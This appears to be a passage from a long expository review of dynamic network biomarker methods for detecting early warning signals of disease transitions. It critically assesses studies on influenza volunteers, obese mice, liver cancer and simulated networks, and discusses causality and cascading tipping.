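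Koizumi and colleagues checked how stable their selection was. When they left out one mouse, on average 75 of the 147 genes remained in the group. When they instead used three-week-old mice of the obese strain as controls, the search returned 209 genes, of which 30 were among the original 147. They found that this overlap was far larger than expected by chance. But both searches used the same five-week mice, so genes that happened to vary widely in those animals could appear in both lists.

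The best safeguard is to test the group on data that were not used to select it. A group that peaked only because of the filter will not peak again in new animals. Five animals are too few to split, because the smaller subset would have at most two animals, and any two genes measured in two animals have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A second experiment is more practical, with the genes, stage and scaling fixed in advance. Even then, a repeated common shock could make the group peak again.

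### Smaller searches and single patients

Local network entropy, a 2012 method, reduces the number of groups to search. In their 2013 review, Liu and colleagues present it as an efficient way to find a DNB in data with very many variables. Using a map of known interactions between genes or proteins, the analyst treats each gene and its direct neighbours as one candidate group, so 10,000 genes give 10,000 candidates. At each time step, the analyst marks which members changed by more than a fixed amount.

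Entropy measures how unpredictable the sequence of marks is. Near the threshold, the leading genes change by more than the fixed amount at almost every step, so the marks hardly vary and the entropy falls, even though the genes fluctuate more. A map from earlier laboratory work keeps many chance correlations out of the search, but the method can't find a leading group whose members the map doesn't connect.

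The single-sample DNB method is designed for cases where samples are scarce. *Quantifying critical states of complex diseases using single-sample dynamic network biomarkers* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2017) compares one patient with a reference set of more than eight samples, usually from healthy people. The distance between a gene's activity in the patient and its reference average replaces the standard deviation. The method calculates the correlation between two genes in the reference set, then recalculates it with the patient added, and treats the change as the patient's contribution. It links gene pairs with a significant change, splits the resulting network into clusters and scores each cluster with a version of the composite index.

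For example, if two genes are uncorrelated in 16 reference samples, adding a patient in whom both are two standard deviations above average raises their correlation from 0 to 0.20. The method's formula converts this rise to a Z score of 3.0, which passes the paper's 1% cut-off. So two genes can become linked just because both have unusual levels in this patient.

One sample isn't enough to tell a wide fluctuation around the normal level from a lasting shift to a new one. A patient whose immune system is already responding to an infection could therefore get a high score. The score might still be a useful warning, but it wouldn't be evidence that the system is losing stability.

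The reference set makes the healthy baseline more reliable without adding information about the patient. Liu and colleagues argue that the method cannot overfit because it learns nothing from the data. But they set the warning threshold of 2.0 empirically, in a study of 17 volunteers infected with influenza. Lowering it to 1.6 gave similar warnings. The volunteers' leading groups ranged from 350 to 1,553 genes, and any two groups overlapped by about 38% on average.

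They also ran a resampling test on thyroid cancer. They made 10,000 random draws of 82 tumours from all stages, and the average score exceeded that of the 82 stage III tumours in 3.2% of the draws. This is a better test than comparing the selected genes with random genes, because every tumour went through the same search. But stage III had the highest score of the four stages. If it wasn't singled out in advance, correcting for that choice could raise the figure to as much as 13%.

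### Curved relationships and groups of three

The Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If one gene is active whenever another is unusually high or low, their Pearson correlation can be 0. *Detection of critical transition states in complex diseases based on distance correlation* (Hou, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses distance correlation instead. It measures whether samples that differ widely in the activity of one gene also differ widely in the activity of the other, so it detects curved relationships too.

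Their method also starts from an interaction map and adds one patient to a reference set. For each gene, it calculates how the total association with its neighbours is divided among them, before and after adding the patient. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two divisions, the least work needed to turn one into the other. The last step picks the 20 highest-scoring genes at each stage and averages over the genes that appear in every stage's list. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the leading group stands out only briefly.

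Hou and colleagues tested the method on four cancers and on diabetic rats. An older entropy method chose the same stage as theirs in three of the five data sets, and a method that uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, did so in two. Nobody knows the true tipping points of these diseases, so these comparisons measure how often the methods agree, not how accurate they are. The reference sets had between 5 and 38 samples, and Hou and colleagues warn that the smaller ones may make the scores unstable.

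The newest variant deals with single-cell measurements, which are noisy and contain many zeros. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HNPP*, argue that correlations between pairs of genes miss interactions among larger groups. Their method links genes whose correlation across cells is at least 0.8 and counts triangles, sets of three genes all linked to each other. A version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, gives high scores to genes that belong to many triangles or vary widely between cells, with a small bonus for genes that regulate others. The warning signal is the average score of the top 5% of genes, relative to the average of all genes.

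The method builds its triangles from pairwise correlations, so it doesn't measure true three-way interactions, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. It also ignores strongly negative correlations, which the original criteria count fully. Having hundreds of cells per stage nearly eliminates the small-sample problem for pairs, but the mixture problem returns when the cells are of different types or at different points of development.

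The significance test also produces significant results too easily, because it compares the newest score with the earlier ones as if the newest score had no random error. With three earlier scores, this doubles the test statistic.

### Comparing the methods

Simulations have a known threshold, so they can be used to test which methods detect it. Tong (2026), in *BCTI*, simulated a network of 16 genes and moved its control parameter from −0.3 to 0.3, across the threshold. Without noise, the original DNB method, two other existing methods and Tong's own method all signalled the transition. With stronger noise, only Tong's method still worked, while the other three became unstable or missed the transition. This matches the small-noise condition in the derivation, though Tong developed the method that performed best.

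Zhong and colleagues compared six methods on six data sets from real cells, covering seven known transitions, mostly in developing cells. Their own method gave a warning one or two sampling times before all seven. A DNB method that searches for modules of genes did so before two, signalled two others only when they happened, was late for one and missed two. Every data set contained a transition, so the comparison favoured early alarms and could not test whether a method also raises them when no transition is coming.

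## Has the method detected disease before onset?

The best evidence comes from a study in which researchers infected 17 volunteers with influenza. Nine fell ill, and a single-sample version of the DNB method flagged all of them before their symptoms began. It also wrongly flagged one of the eight who stayed well. The other main studies measured each animal or piece of tissue only once, so they couldn't test whether an individual with a high index later developed the disease. Researchers instead took the time of onset from other animals, other patients or earlier publications.

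| Disease | Samples | Signal | Onset | Onset seen in the same individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung injury from phosgene, mice | 2 to 5 per period | 8 hours after exposure | Main effects within 8 hours, 50–60% mortality after 12 hours | No |
| Liver cancer after hepatitis C, people | 48 tissue samples from five stages | Low-grade nodules | Very early cancer, two stages later | No |
| Type 1 diabetes, mice | 35 mice at six ages | 10 days and 8 weeks | Inflammation at 3 to 4 weeks, high blood sugar from about 12 weeks | No |
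| Influenza, people | 17 volunteers, up to 16 blood samples each | At least 8 hours before symptoms | 49 hours after infection on average | Yes |
| Metabolic syndrome, mice | 4 or 5 mice of each strain at five ages | 5 weeks | About 8 to 12 weeks | No |

The metabolic syndrome study is the only one in which researchers collected data to test the method. The other analyses used public data from experiments done for other purposes.

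### Lung injury, diabetes and cancer

In the phosgene data, Chen and colleagues (2012) found that the index for a group of 220 genes peaked 8 hours after exposure. Li, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Deciphering deterioration mechanisms of complex diseases*, searched the same data with a different method and also found a peak at 8 hours. The mice were probably already ill by then, since Li and colleagues report that the most prominent effects in the original experiment occurred within the first 8 hours, as fluid built up in the lungs. The index therefore peaked before most of the deaths but not clearly before the injury, which agrees with Vafaee's interpretation of the 8-hour samples.

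Phosgene poisoning is also an odd test of the theory, because the gas is a sudden shock and the theory describes systems pushed gradually toward a transition. Mice that react to the gas at different speeds could produce the same false warning as a mixture of healthy and ill animals.

The type 1 diabetes study used female non-obese diabetic (NOD) mice. In these mice, immune cells usually gather around the insulin-producing islets of the pancreas at 3 to 4 weeks of age, and blood sugar usually rises from about 12 weeks. The index peaked at 10 days and at 8 weeks, in each case one sampling age before a known event. But a random choice of two of the six sampling ages would give this pair one time in 15, and the researchers decided that there were two peaks only after seeing the scores. They also calculated the index only for NOD mice. The first peak could therefore be due to ordinary growth,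 since the immune system of a 10-day-old mouse is still maturing.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Low-Grade Dysplastic Nodules Revealed as the Tipping Point during Multistep Hepatocarcinogenesis*, looked for the stage just before liver cancer in people with hepatitis C. In these patients the liver typically passes from cirrhosis, or scarring, through low-grade and then high-grade nodules of abnormal cells to cancer. The 48 samples ranged from 10 normal livers to 8 very early cancers. The index for a group of 59 genes was highest in the 10 low-grade nodules.

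Those 10 samples were unusually mixed. When Lu and colleagues sorted all the samples by gene activity, some low-grade nodules fell among the cirrhosis samples and others among the high-grade nodules. Such a mixture can create a false warning, but only through genes whose levels differ between the two kinds of tissue. Just 2 of the 59 genes differed significantly between cirrhosis and high-grade nodules, so the mixture probably doesn't explain the group.

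Differences in hepatitis activity between patients are another possible explanation, and a harder one to exclude. Many of the 59 genes belong to the interferon response, which switches on a large set of antiviral genes together. If hepatitis was active in some of these patients and quiet in others, the genes would vary widely and in step. Lu and colleagues used data from a separate set of patients, but they tested whether the 59 genes predicted survival in people who already had liver cancer. The study also can't show how long before cancer a warning would appear, because nobody followed a nodule until it became cancer.

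Comparisons between cancer stages can disagree even when they use the same tumours. Using the single-sample method, Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that the average score of stomach tumours peaked at stage IIIB, the last stage before the cancer spreads to distant organs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Critical State of Complex Diseases by Single-Sample-Based Hidden Markov Model*, found the peak at stage IIIA in the same public collection of 141 tumours. For lung cancer, the 2017 score also peaked at stage IIIB, which had only 10 tumours, the fewest of the seven stages. Averages of small sets vary more by chance, so the smallest stage is the most likely to produce an extreme value.

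### Seventeen volunteers with influenza

The influenza data suit the question better, because each volunteer gave blood repeatedly and only some fell ill. Researchers put live H3N2 virus into the noses of 17 healthy adults and took blood from each 16 times, from a day before infection to 108 hours after it. *CPMI*, a paper on a later method, reports that 4 of the 272 samples are missing. Symptoms began after 49 hours on average and were worst after 91 hours.

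Liu and colleagues compared every sample with a reference set of 16 samples from the day before infection. All nine volunteers who fell ill scored above the threshold at least 8 hours before their symptoms began. Of the eight who stayed well, seven never scored above it, and one did at some of the later sampling times.

These rates are uncertain because the study included so few people. The 95% confidence interval is 66% to 100% for the detection rate (nine out of nine) and 0.3% to 53% for the false-alarm rate (one out of eight). Liu and colleagues also set the threshold using the same volunteers, which probably makes both rates look better than they would in new people.

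More than half of the volunteers fell ill, a far higher share than a doctor would see among people who feel well. Suppose 1 person in 100 is about to get influenza, and the method catches every case but also flags one healthy person in eight. It would raise about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Repeated testing makes this worse. Even if each sample had only a 1% chance of a false alarm, 15 samples would flag about one healthy person in seven.

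Liu and colleagues suggest that the healthy volunteer with a high score might need a different threshold, because this was the only non-white person among the eight. Alternatively, the volunteer may have reached the critical state and then recovered. This is possible in theory, since the pre-disease state should be reversible, but any false alarm could be explained the same way. Testing the explanation would require independent evidence that the person came close to falling ill, such as the amount of virus in the nose.

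Several other methods have since produced results on these 17 people. The 2019 paper uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states nobody can observe directly. For each volunteer, Liu and colleagues fitted the model to changes in gene correlations in the early samples, when the person was presumably still stable. They then estimated the probability that the newest sample no longer matched that stable state. Their method flagged all nine ill volunteers before symptoms appeared, but it also flagged two of the eight healthy ones, a false-positive rate of 25%.

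A 2021 study, *Identifying Critical States of Complex Diseases by Single-Sample Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used each volunteer's first two samples as the reference. This removes lasting differences between people, although two samples are a very small baseline. Scores changed significantly only in the volunteers who fell ill. But anyone developing a method on this data set can know in advance which volunteers fell ill, and a method that failed on it might never be published. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than a single success with new volunteers would be.

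Analyses that pool the volunteers differ on when the warning appears. Chen and Li placed it 29 hours after infection, 20 hours before the average onset of symptoms. Li and colleagues placed it at 45 hours, 4 hours before the average onset, when some volunteers probably already had symptoms.

The score seems to reflect an immune response already under way. The leading groups of the nine volunteers who fell ill shared 25 genes, 19 of which have known links to the response to viruses. Li and colleagues found that the genes in the group they identified were more active on average in volunteers who fell ill than in those who stayed well. An ordinary test of average gene activity might therefore have given the same warning. Comparing the two methods on the same blood samples would be a fairer trial.

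The virus had also been in the body since hour 0, so "before onset" means before symptoms, not before infection. A few hours' notice could still be useful, for example to start antiviral drugs sooner.

### An experiment designed for the method

Koizumi and colleagues designed their 2019 experiment around the theory. They used TSOD mice, which become obese and develop metabolic syndrome, a combination of problems such as high blood sugar, high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. The controls were TSNO mice, a related strain that doesn't become obese. The team sampled fat from four or five mice of each strain every week from 3 to 7 weeks of age, and fluctuations in the expression of the 147 genes peaked at 5 weeks. In a follow-up paper, *Suppression of Dynamical Network Biomarker Signals at the Predisease State*, Koizumi, Oku and colleagues (2020) reported a total of 24,217 genes, so the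 leading group was about 0.6% of them.

At 5 weeks the mice were, on average, still below the thresholds for obesity (40 g) and prediabetes (200 mg of glucose per decilitre of blood). Two inflammation genes that become more active later had hardly changed. Earlier studies place the onset of metabolic syndrome in this strain at about 8 to 12 weeks, so the signal would have come three to seven weeks before onset. The experiment stopped at 7 weeks, so this estimate assumes that these mice would have followed the same course.

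Koizumi and colleagues suggest that the fat tissue crossed a threshold between 5 and 6 weeks and that changes in the rest of the body followed. This would explain why the fluctuations and correlations fell again at 6 weeks. But if the fat had moved to a new stable state, the average activity of many genes should have changed lastingly. A principal component analysis of all the genes showed no abrupt change at any age. The number of genes whose average activity differed clearly between the two strains also showed no lasting jump: it was 889 at 3 weeks, 852 at 4 weeks, 1,321 at 5 weeks, 664 at 6 weeks and 1,296 at 7 weeks. A transition in a small part of the network might not show up in these totals, but the main evidence for a transition is still the peak in fluctuations and correlations that was supposed to predict it.

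The control strain also helps less than one might expect, because the search favoured genes that fluctuated more in the obese strain at 5 weeks. At that age, TSOD mice already have different gut bacteria from the control strain and higher levels of a marker of oxidative stress, which is damage from reactive forms of oxygen. Koizumi and colleagues acknowledge both differences.

### Have the results held up on new data?

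In all five studies in the table, researchers chose the leading genes from the same samples in which they reported the peak. A real test would need new animals or patients, ideally measured by a different laboratory.

Li and colleagues, who worked at a different university from the method's developers, report that most of their genes for lung injury and influenza also appear in earlier lists. They used the same public measurements, so this overlap shows that different calculations can find similar groups in the same data, but not that new mice or new volunteers would give the same genes. Their groups are also smaller, which they consider an advantage because they think groups of 143 or 220 genes are unrealistic for clinical diagnosis.

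A second influenza experiment comes closer to a repeat. According to *Gene expression ranking change based single sample pre-disease state detection*, its data cover 23 volunteers, nine of whom developed symptoms. Li and colleagues analysed this experiment's infections with H1N1, another influenza virus. The index peaked at 53 hours, and symptoms began at 61 hours on average. But they looked for a new group of genes in these data and did not test the group from the first experiment. Both groups consist of genes from the innate immune response, the body's first general defence against infection, so the second experiment supports the finding that these genes respond before symptoms.

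Another laboratory studied influenza in cultured human airway cells. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Early Warning Signal of Influenza A Disease*, compared 10 infected samples, taken between 15 minutes and 18 hours after infection, with 10 uninfected ones, and reported a leading group of 144 genes and a signal at 6 hours. They name about 40 of these genes, and none is among the seven influenza-related genes that Li and colleagues highlight. Airway cells and blood may respond differently, so the mismatch doesn't refute either list.

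The group is doubtful, though. Its correlation with outside genes was relatively high, but the theory requires it to be low. The average correlation inside the group was 0.30, barely more than the 0.27 that unrelated genes give with 10 samples. The search also started from 264 genes that had passed a 5% significance test, although about 700 of the 13,915 genes would be expected to pass by chance alone. Cultured cells also don't develop symptoms, so the experiment couldn't test whether the signal appears before disease onset.

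The 2020 follow-up to the obese mouse study came from the same laboratory. It tracked the same 147 genes to judge a treatment and did not repeat the search for the gene group.

### Clinical trials and recent work

In a prospective trial, researchers would fix the genes, the score and the threshold in advance, then follow people who are not yet ill to check whether the warning comes before the disease. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention no such trial in people in their short review, *Hallmarks of the pre-disease state*. They may have left one out, but Luonan Chen is one of the method's inventors and would have good reason to cite one.

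According to the review, Japan set up a large publicly funded research project on very early disease prediction in 2019, and China's main science foundation has run special projects on measuring the pre-disease state since 2022. These programmes could lead to trials, but the review gives no clinical results from them.

New methods from 2025 and 2026 have mostly relied on existing data, as in the cancer, rat and single-cell comparisons by Hou and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. The obstacles have changed little since the early studies. *sPGGM*, a 2025 paper on another single-sample method, lists noisy data, differences between patients and small samples as difficulties. *Toward A Pre-disease State-centered New Paradigm in Multi-omics Research*, a 2026 review, describes separating biological signals from noise as a major unsolved problem.

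A trial would also have to detect a brief signal. In the obese mice, the peak stood out at only one of the five weekly measurements. Koizumi and colleagues conclude that detecting a similar signal in people would require weekly gene measurements, which may be too expensive to be practical. They hope to find a cheaper marker that lasts longer.

Heart attacks and strokes are harder still, because the early changes cause no symptoms and the person is usually not in hospital. Chen and colleagues propose continuous sensors for these cases. But they argue that early molecular disturbances often average out across the whole body, so clinical indicators fluctuate less than gene activity. If that is right, a wristband that records heart rate could miss a warning that a test of gene activity would detect.

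Another proposal is to train AI models on large databases of intensive care records, including MIMIC, eICU and HiRID. These patients are already seriously ill, so the records can't show how a healthy person first becomes sick. But they could show whether a warning comes before a patient gets worse, because intensive care staff measure each patient repeatedly and record when deterioration begins. Most studies so far have lacked this information.

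## Does the leading group cause the transition or only show it first?

The three criteria cannot show whether the leading group causes the transition. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2012 paper that the method finds the variables that respond first as a system loses stability, not the factors that drive the change. A doctor can use any variable that responds early as a warning, but preventing the disease requires knowing which variables to act on, and the leading group may not contain them.

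### A river that feeds a lake

Suppose a river flows into a lake. Let x be the river's murkiness and y the lake's, each measured as a deviation from its usual level. The river affects the lake, but the lake can't affect the river:

x(k+1) = a · x(k) + noise

y(k+1) = 0.4 · x(k) + b · y(k) + noise

Here a and b are the fractions of a deviation that the river and the lake keep from one day to the next. Because the influence runs only one way, a and b are also the system's two eigenvalues, so the system nears a threshold if either approaches 1. The table compares three cases, with independent noise of variance 1 in both variables.

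| | Neither slow (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | River slow (a = 0.99, b = 0.5) | Lake slow (a = 0.5, b = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of river | 1.15 | 7.09 | 1.15 |
| Standard deviation of lake | 1.34 | 5.75 | 9.05 |
| Correlation between them | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Lake ten days after a push of 1 on the river | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Lake ten days after a push of 1 on the lake | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

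When the river recovers slowly, the slow mode is (1, 0.82), meaning that the lake deviates by 0.82 for every unit of deviation in the river. Both variables fluctuate widely and together, so both join the leading group. But the lake only follows the river. Stirring up mud in the lake has no lasting effect, because the lake clears within days and the river is unaffected.

When the lake is slow, the slow mode is (0, 1), and only the lake joins the group. A push on the river still leaves the lake much murkier ten days later, and the river's disturbances account for 39% of the lake's variance. But the river has the statistics of a typical variable outside the group, with an ordinary standard deviation and a correlation with the lake that has dropped from 0.23 to 0.05. The correlation is low because the lake's level today reflects months of river water, and today's river level is a tiny part of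 that.

So each variable has a second weight besides its loading, which measures how strongly a push on that variable sets off the slow mode. When the lake is slow, the river and lake have loadings of 0 and 1 but second weights of 0.82 and 1. The two sets of weights are the same if every influence is equally strong in both directions, as in the earlier example of algae and mud. Covariances reveal the loadings but not the second weights.

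Pushing a variable also does not necessarily make the system more stable. If engineers kept the slow lake's river at its usual level, they would remove 39% of the lake's variance, but b would still be 0.99 and the lake would be just as close to its threshold. Only the control parameter, which raised b, can change that. It may not be measured, and if it changes smoothly, like the fertilizer in the original lake example, it will not fluctuate enough to join the leading group.

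### Experiments on members of the group

Biologists can test whether a gene matters by raising or lowering its activity. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic network biomarker indicates pulmonary metastasis at the tipping point*, did this for liver cancer that spreads to the lungs. They implanted pieces of human tumour into the livers of mice and measured gene activity in five mice in each of weeks 2 to 5. The index peaked in week 3 for a group of 334 genes, and tumours appeared in the lungs in week 5. The paper's text puts the first cancer cells in the blood in week 4, but a figure caption puts them in week 3.

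Yang and colleagues then ranked the 334 genes by their place in known networks and pathways and by whether their average activity changed, and CALML3 ranked first. When they raised its activity in a strongly metastatic cell line, where it is normally low, the cells grew more slowly and invaded less. Mice that received these cells had smaller tumours and fewer lung metastases. Deleting the gene in a less metastatic line had the opposite effect in culture.

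This is good evidence that CALML3 restrains the cancer, but it doesn't show that the gene's fluctuations in week 3 contributed to the transition. Many genes affect how fast cancer cells grow, and smaller tumours may release fewer cells. The ranking also used information other than fluctuation, so it might have found an equally powerful gene outside the group. Patient data add only an association. Among 270 patients, CALML3 was low in 86% of those with lung metastases and 41% of those without, which would also happen if advancing cancer switched the gene off.

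Yu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic network biomarker C1QTNF1 regulates tumor formation at the tipping point*, came closer to testing prevention. They injected mice with a chemical that causes liver cancer and examined four mice each month for eight months. The index peaked in month 6, two months before tumours appeared. The same kind of ranking picked out the gene C1QTNF1. In other mice, they injected a virus after month 5 to raise the gene's activity in the liver. At month 12 these mice had no liver tumours, while mice given a control virus did.

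Acting before the predicted transition prevented the disease. But the experiment had no group treated later, so it can't show whether the timing mattered. C1QTNF1 also slowed the growth of established human cancer cells under the skin of other mice, so it seems to work against tumours in general. Yu and colleagues suspect that platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, are the main source of the protein. If so, the gene's fluctuation in liver samples might partly reflect how much blood each sample contained.

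In 2020, Koizumi and colleagues treated mice from the obese strain in which the index peaked at five weeks. They gave the mice bofutsushosan, a Japanese formula of 18 herbs and minerals used against obesity, every day from week 3. At five weeks, 134 of the 147 genes in the leading group fluctuated less than in untreated mice, 80 of them by more than half. The group's average standard deviation fell to 45% of the untreated value, and its average correlation fell to 7%, after subtracting the correlation that chance produces with so few samples. At seven weeks, the treated mice weighed less and had lower blood sugar.

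The formula acts on the whole animal, so the result can't show that the 147 genes cause anything. The formula altered the average activity of 696 genes, but only 6 of the 147 were among them, about as many as expected by chance. The result fits the idea that a treatment can restore stability and so remove the warning signal, as reducing b would in the river and lake.

But much of the fall could come from how the genes were chosen. Koizumi and colleagues had picked them because they varied widely in untreated mice at five weeks, and the 2020 comparison probably used those same mice as its untreated group. Almost any other group of mice would then show smaller fluctuations in those genes, with or without the formula. Comparing the treated mice with a second untreated group would have shown how much of the fall the treatment caused. The groups were also small, with three to five mice at each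 age.

To find which of the 147 genes would make good targets, Akagi, Jin and colleagues ranked them by their loadings, estimated from the main direction of variation in the data (*Integration of Dynamical Network Biomarkers, Control Theory and Drosophila Model Identifies Vasa/DDX4*, 2025). In the river and lake example, the same calculation gives loadings of 0.78 for the river and 0.63 for the lake when the river is slow, although pushing the lake achieves nothing. When the lake is slow, the river's loading is 0.007, although pushing the river works nearly as well as pushing the lake. The ranking would be a good guide to targets only if influences ran about equally in both directions.

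The researchers dropped two of the top ten genes, which make no protein. They tested the fruit fly counterparts of six of the other eight by reducing each gene's activity in the fat body, the fly's equivalent of fat tissue and liver. A fatty diet normally helps flies survive starvation longer. When the gene *vasa* (DDX4 in mammals) was less active, male flies lost this advantage and stored fat in smaller droplets. Females showed no significant difference, although the drug used to trigger the reduction in gene activity may have masked one.

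One success in six shows that *vasa* affects fat metabolism in flies, but without a comparison set of randomly chosen genes, it doesn't show that the ranking finds targets better than chance. The flies were also not approaching any transition. Akagi and colleagues caution that some candidates will not work and that the ranking doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower a gene's activity.

Traces of testis tissue may explain the many reproductive genes in the group, but at least one of them, *vasa*, could have varied in the fat itself. *Vasa* is best known from egg and sperm cells, but Akagi and colleagues found it active in the flies' fat body, and public data show it in some fat cells of mice and people.

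### Can measurements show the direction of influence?

Most experiments of this kind are impossible on an economy or a human patient, so researchers have tried to infer the direction of causation from the data. They usually start with Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. A variable X Granger-causes a variable Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than the past values of Y alone.

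In the river and lake example, Granger causality identifies the river as a driver, although the river is outside the leading group and correlation would miss it. When the lake is slow, using today's river level as well as today's lake level to predict tomorrow's lake level reduces the variance of the prediction error by 18%. Today's lake level doesn't improve predictions of the river.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition* that, near a threshold, Granger causality from a variable in the group to one outside it falls to zero as the variance of the slow mode grows. In the other direction, and between two members of the group, it stays bounded and need not vanish. Between two outside variables it doesn't change.

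The causal network marker is the number of member–outsider pairs divided by the total causal strength from members to outsiders, so it grows without limit as that strength falls toward zero near the threshold. One version uses Granger causality. Another uses transfer entropy, which measures how much one variable's present reduces uncertainty about another's future and can also detect nonlinear relationships. The marker uses this causal strength in place of the composite index's correlation between members and outsiders. It doesn't use the influence of outsiders on members, which is where an outside driver would show up.

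The Granger causality between two genes can disappear even though one still physically influences the other. Bian and colleagues tested the marker on the simulated five-gene network from the 2012 paper, in which genes 1 and 2 form the leading group. In the equations, both genes have the same direct effect on gene 5. In the slow mode, gene 1 rises exactly as much as gene 2 falls, so their effects on gene 5 cancel. As the slow mode grows, the level of gene 1 alone becomes useless for predicting gene 5, and the Granger causality between them disappears. But if an experimenter raised gene 1 by itself, gene 5 would still respond until gene 2 fell enough to offset the change.

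Bian and colleagues also applied the markers to electrical recordings from inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. They report an accuracy of 92% for the causal markers and 79% for the DNB index. On its own, each causal marker did worse than the DNB index, with 68% for the Granger version and 74% for the transfer entropy version. The 92% seems to count a seizure as detected if either marker rose. Two independent markers with those success rates would together detect 92% of seizures just because each seizure has two chances to be detected.

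The comparison has two further weaknesses. Bian and colleagues divided the electrodes into members and outsiders by their variance during the onset period, which nobody could know in advance. They also suggest that seizures flagged by only one marker may have a linear or a nonlinear cause. But they argue that fluctuations around a stable state are nearly normal, so the two measures should agree. Disagreement could mean that the theory doesn't fit those seizures, or just that the estimates are noisy.

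Even a perfect estimate of Granger causality can mislead if an important variable goes unmeasured. If a rainstorm muddied a river after one day and a lake after two, the river's muddiness would predict the lake's even if no water flowed between them. Estimating Granger causality also requires repeated, closely spaced measurements of the same system, which most disease studies lack.

Tong's 2026 Bayesian network method can work with one sample per animal or patient. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead from each variable to those that depend on it. The method models every gene as a weighted sum of the genes that point to it, plus noise. It starts from a random diagram and adds, removes or reverses arrows as long as this lowers a score equal to the total squared prediction error plus a penalty for each arrow.

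Samples taken at a single moment contain little information about the direction of causation, and this score can reverse it. For two variables, the score is lower when the arrow points to the one with the larger variance, regardless of which is the cause. When the river is slow, its variance is 50 and the lake's is 33. An arrow from river to lake leaves a total squared error of 52 per sample, while an arrow from lake to river leaves 36, so the method would select the arrow from lake to river. If the analyst first rescales both variables to the same variance, the two arrows tie.

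The transitions that the theory describes usually come from feedback, such as algae and mud reinforcing each other. A Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it has to leave out part of that feedback.

Near the threshold, the arrows become even less reliable because the group's members move so closely together that the method can't separate their effects. In Tong's simulation of 16 genes, the method recovered 12 correct arrows far from the threshold and 6 close to it. In data from colon tumours, it found 6 of the 15 arrows in a standard pathway map at stage I, along with 14 that were not on the map. At stage IIB, which Tong identifies as the critical state, it found 2 of the 15, about what random guessing would give. In lung tumours, it found none of the 12 arrows at the critical stage.

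Tong treats this loss of accuracy as a second warning sign, which is reasonable for detecting a transition. But the loss means the method gives the least information about causes just when a doctor would want to intervene. The sign isn't specific, since the method also found only 2 of the 15 colon arrows at stage IV.

### When one system tips another

In the river and lake, one variable feeds another, but only one of them is near a threshold. Two connected systems can also each have a threshold of their own. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow upstream system x that feeds a faster downstream system y:

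dx/dt = 3x − x³ + Λ(t)

0.05 · dy/dt = 3y − y³ + M(x)

Λ is the slowly changing outside condition, and M is the effect of x on y. Each system has two stable states and jumps from the lower to the upper one when its last term, Λ or M, rises past 2. The factor 0.05 makes y react 20 times as fast as x.

In one setting, Λ rises gradually from 0 to 4, and M is zero unless x lies between 0 and 1, where it peaks at 2.5. The upstream system, x, starts at −1.73 and reaches its threshold at −1. M stays at zero during this slow approach, so the downstream system, y, recovers from disturbances exactly as fast as before, and no analysis of y alone could detect the coming transition. Then x jumps and passes through the range where M is not zero. Λ takes about 44 time units to complete the middle 80% of its rise, but M climbs from 0 to 2 in about a tenth of a unit, so any warning in y has to appear within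 that tenth.

Ashwin and colleagues call this downstream-within-upstream tipping. They conclude that warnings for the downstream system typically last only about as long as the upstream jump, however slowly the original condition changed. An analyst who measures both systems will see x fluctuate more widely as Λ rises while y does not, so the leading group correctly identifies the driver. But people who care mainly about y and measure only y will have almost no time to react.

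The order of the jumps doesn't show which system is the driver either. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025), a related paper, lists the possible sequences. The downstream system can jump after the upstream one, overlap with it, finish before the upstream jump is over, or jump first. For example, if M = 3.5 + 1.2x, then M passes 2 when Λ is only about 1.8, so y jumps while x is still in its old state. Near that point y is the slow variable, and the leading group would consist of y alone, as with the slow lake, even though x drives y.

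The leading group can also change as the system nears the threshold. Ashwin and colleagues give an example in which x approaches a threshold while a second variable, weakly linked to x, recovers at a constant, moderate rate. Far from the threshold, the second variable recovers more slowly than x, so it dominates the slow mode even though x is the variable that will jump. In their simulation, x becomes the slower of the two only about 30 time units before the threshold. An earlier search would have picked the wrong variable, so an analyst has to repeat the search as new data arrive.

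## How often does the warning fail, and does picking a group help?

Nobody yet knows how often these warnings fail in general, because most studies include only systems that did change abruptly. Researchers know more about how they fail. For example, some abrupt changes give no warning at all. In simulated networks, a few well-chosen variables usually warn about as well as the full set, and sometimes slightly better, so the main benefit of choosing a group is having fewer variables to measure.

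### A few nodes or all of them?

Researchers usually study this question by simulating networks of connected nodes, which could stand for species, regions or genes. They calculate warning signals from a few sentinel nodes and compare them with signals from the whole network. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023) gave every node a low and a high stable state and let each node push its neighbours upward. As they strengthened this coupling, the nodes jumped to the high state in batches, with stretches in between where none jumped.

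Kendall's τ measures how consistently a signal rises during each quiet stretch before a jump. It is 1 if the signal rises at every step, 0 if it has no trend and −1 if it falls at every step. Monitoring five nodes was enough in networks of about 100. The best five were low nodes that received the most input from their neighbours, since these were closest to jumping. Across ten networks, the average standard deviation of these five had a τ of 0.87, compared with about 0.8 for all nodes.

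When MacLaren and colleagues started with every node in the high state and weakened the coupling, nodes chosen by the same rule gave no useful warning. The best sentinels were the nodes with the least input, which were the first to lose the support that kept them in the high state. Choosing well therefore required knowing the network's structure and which way the system would tip.

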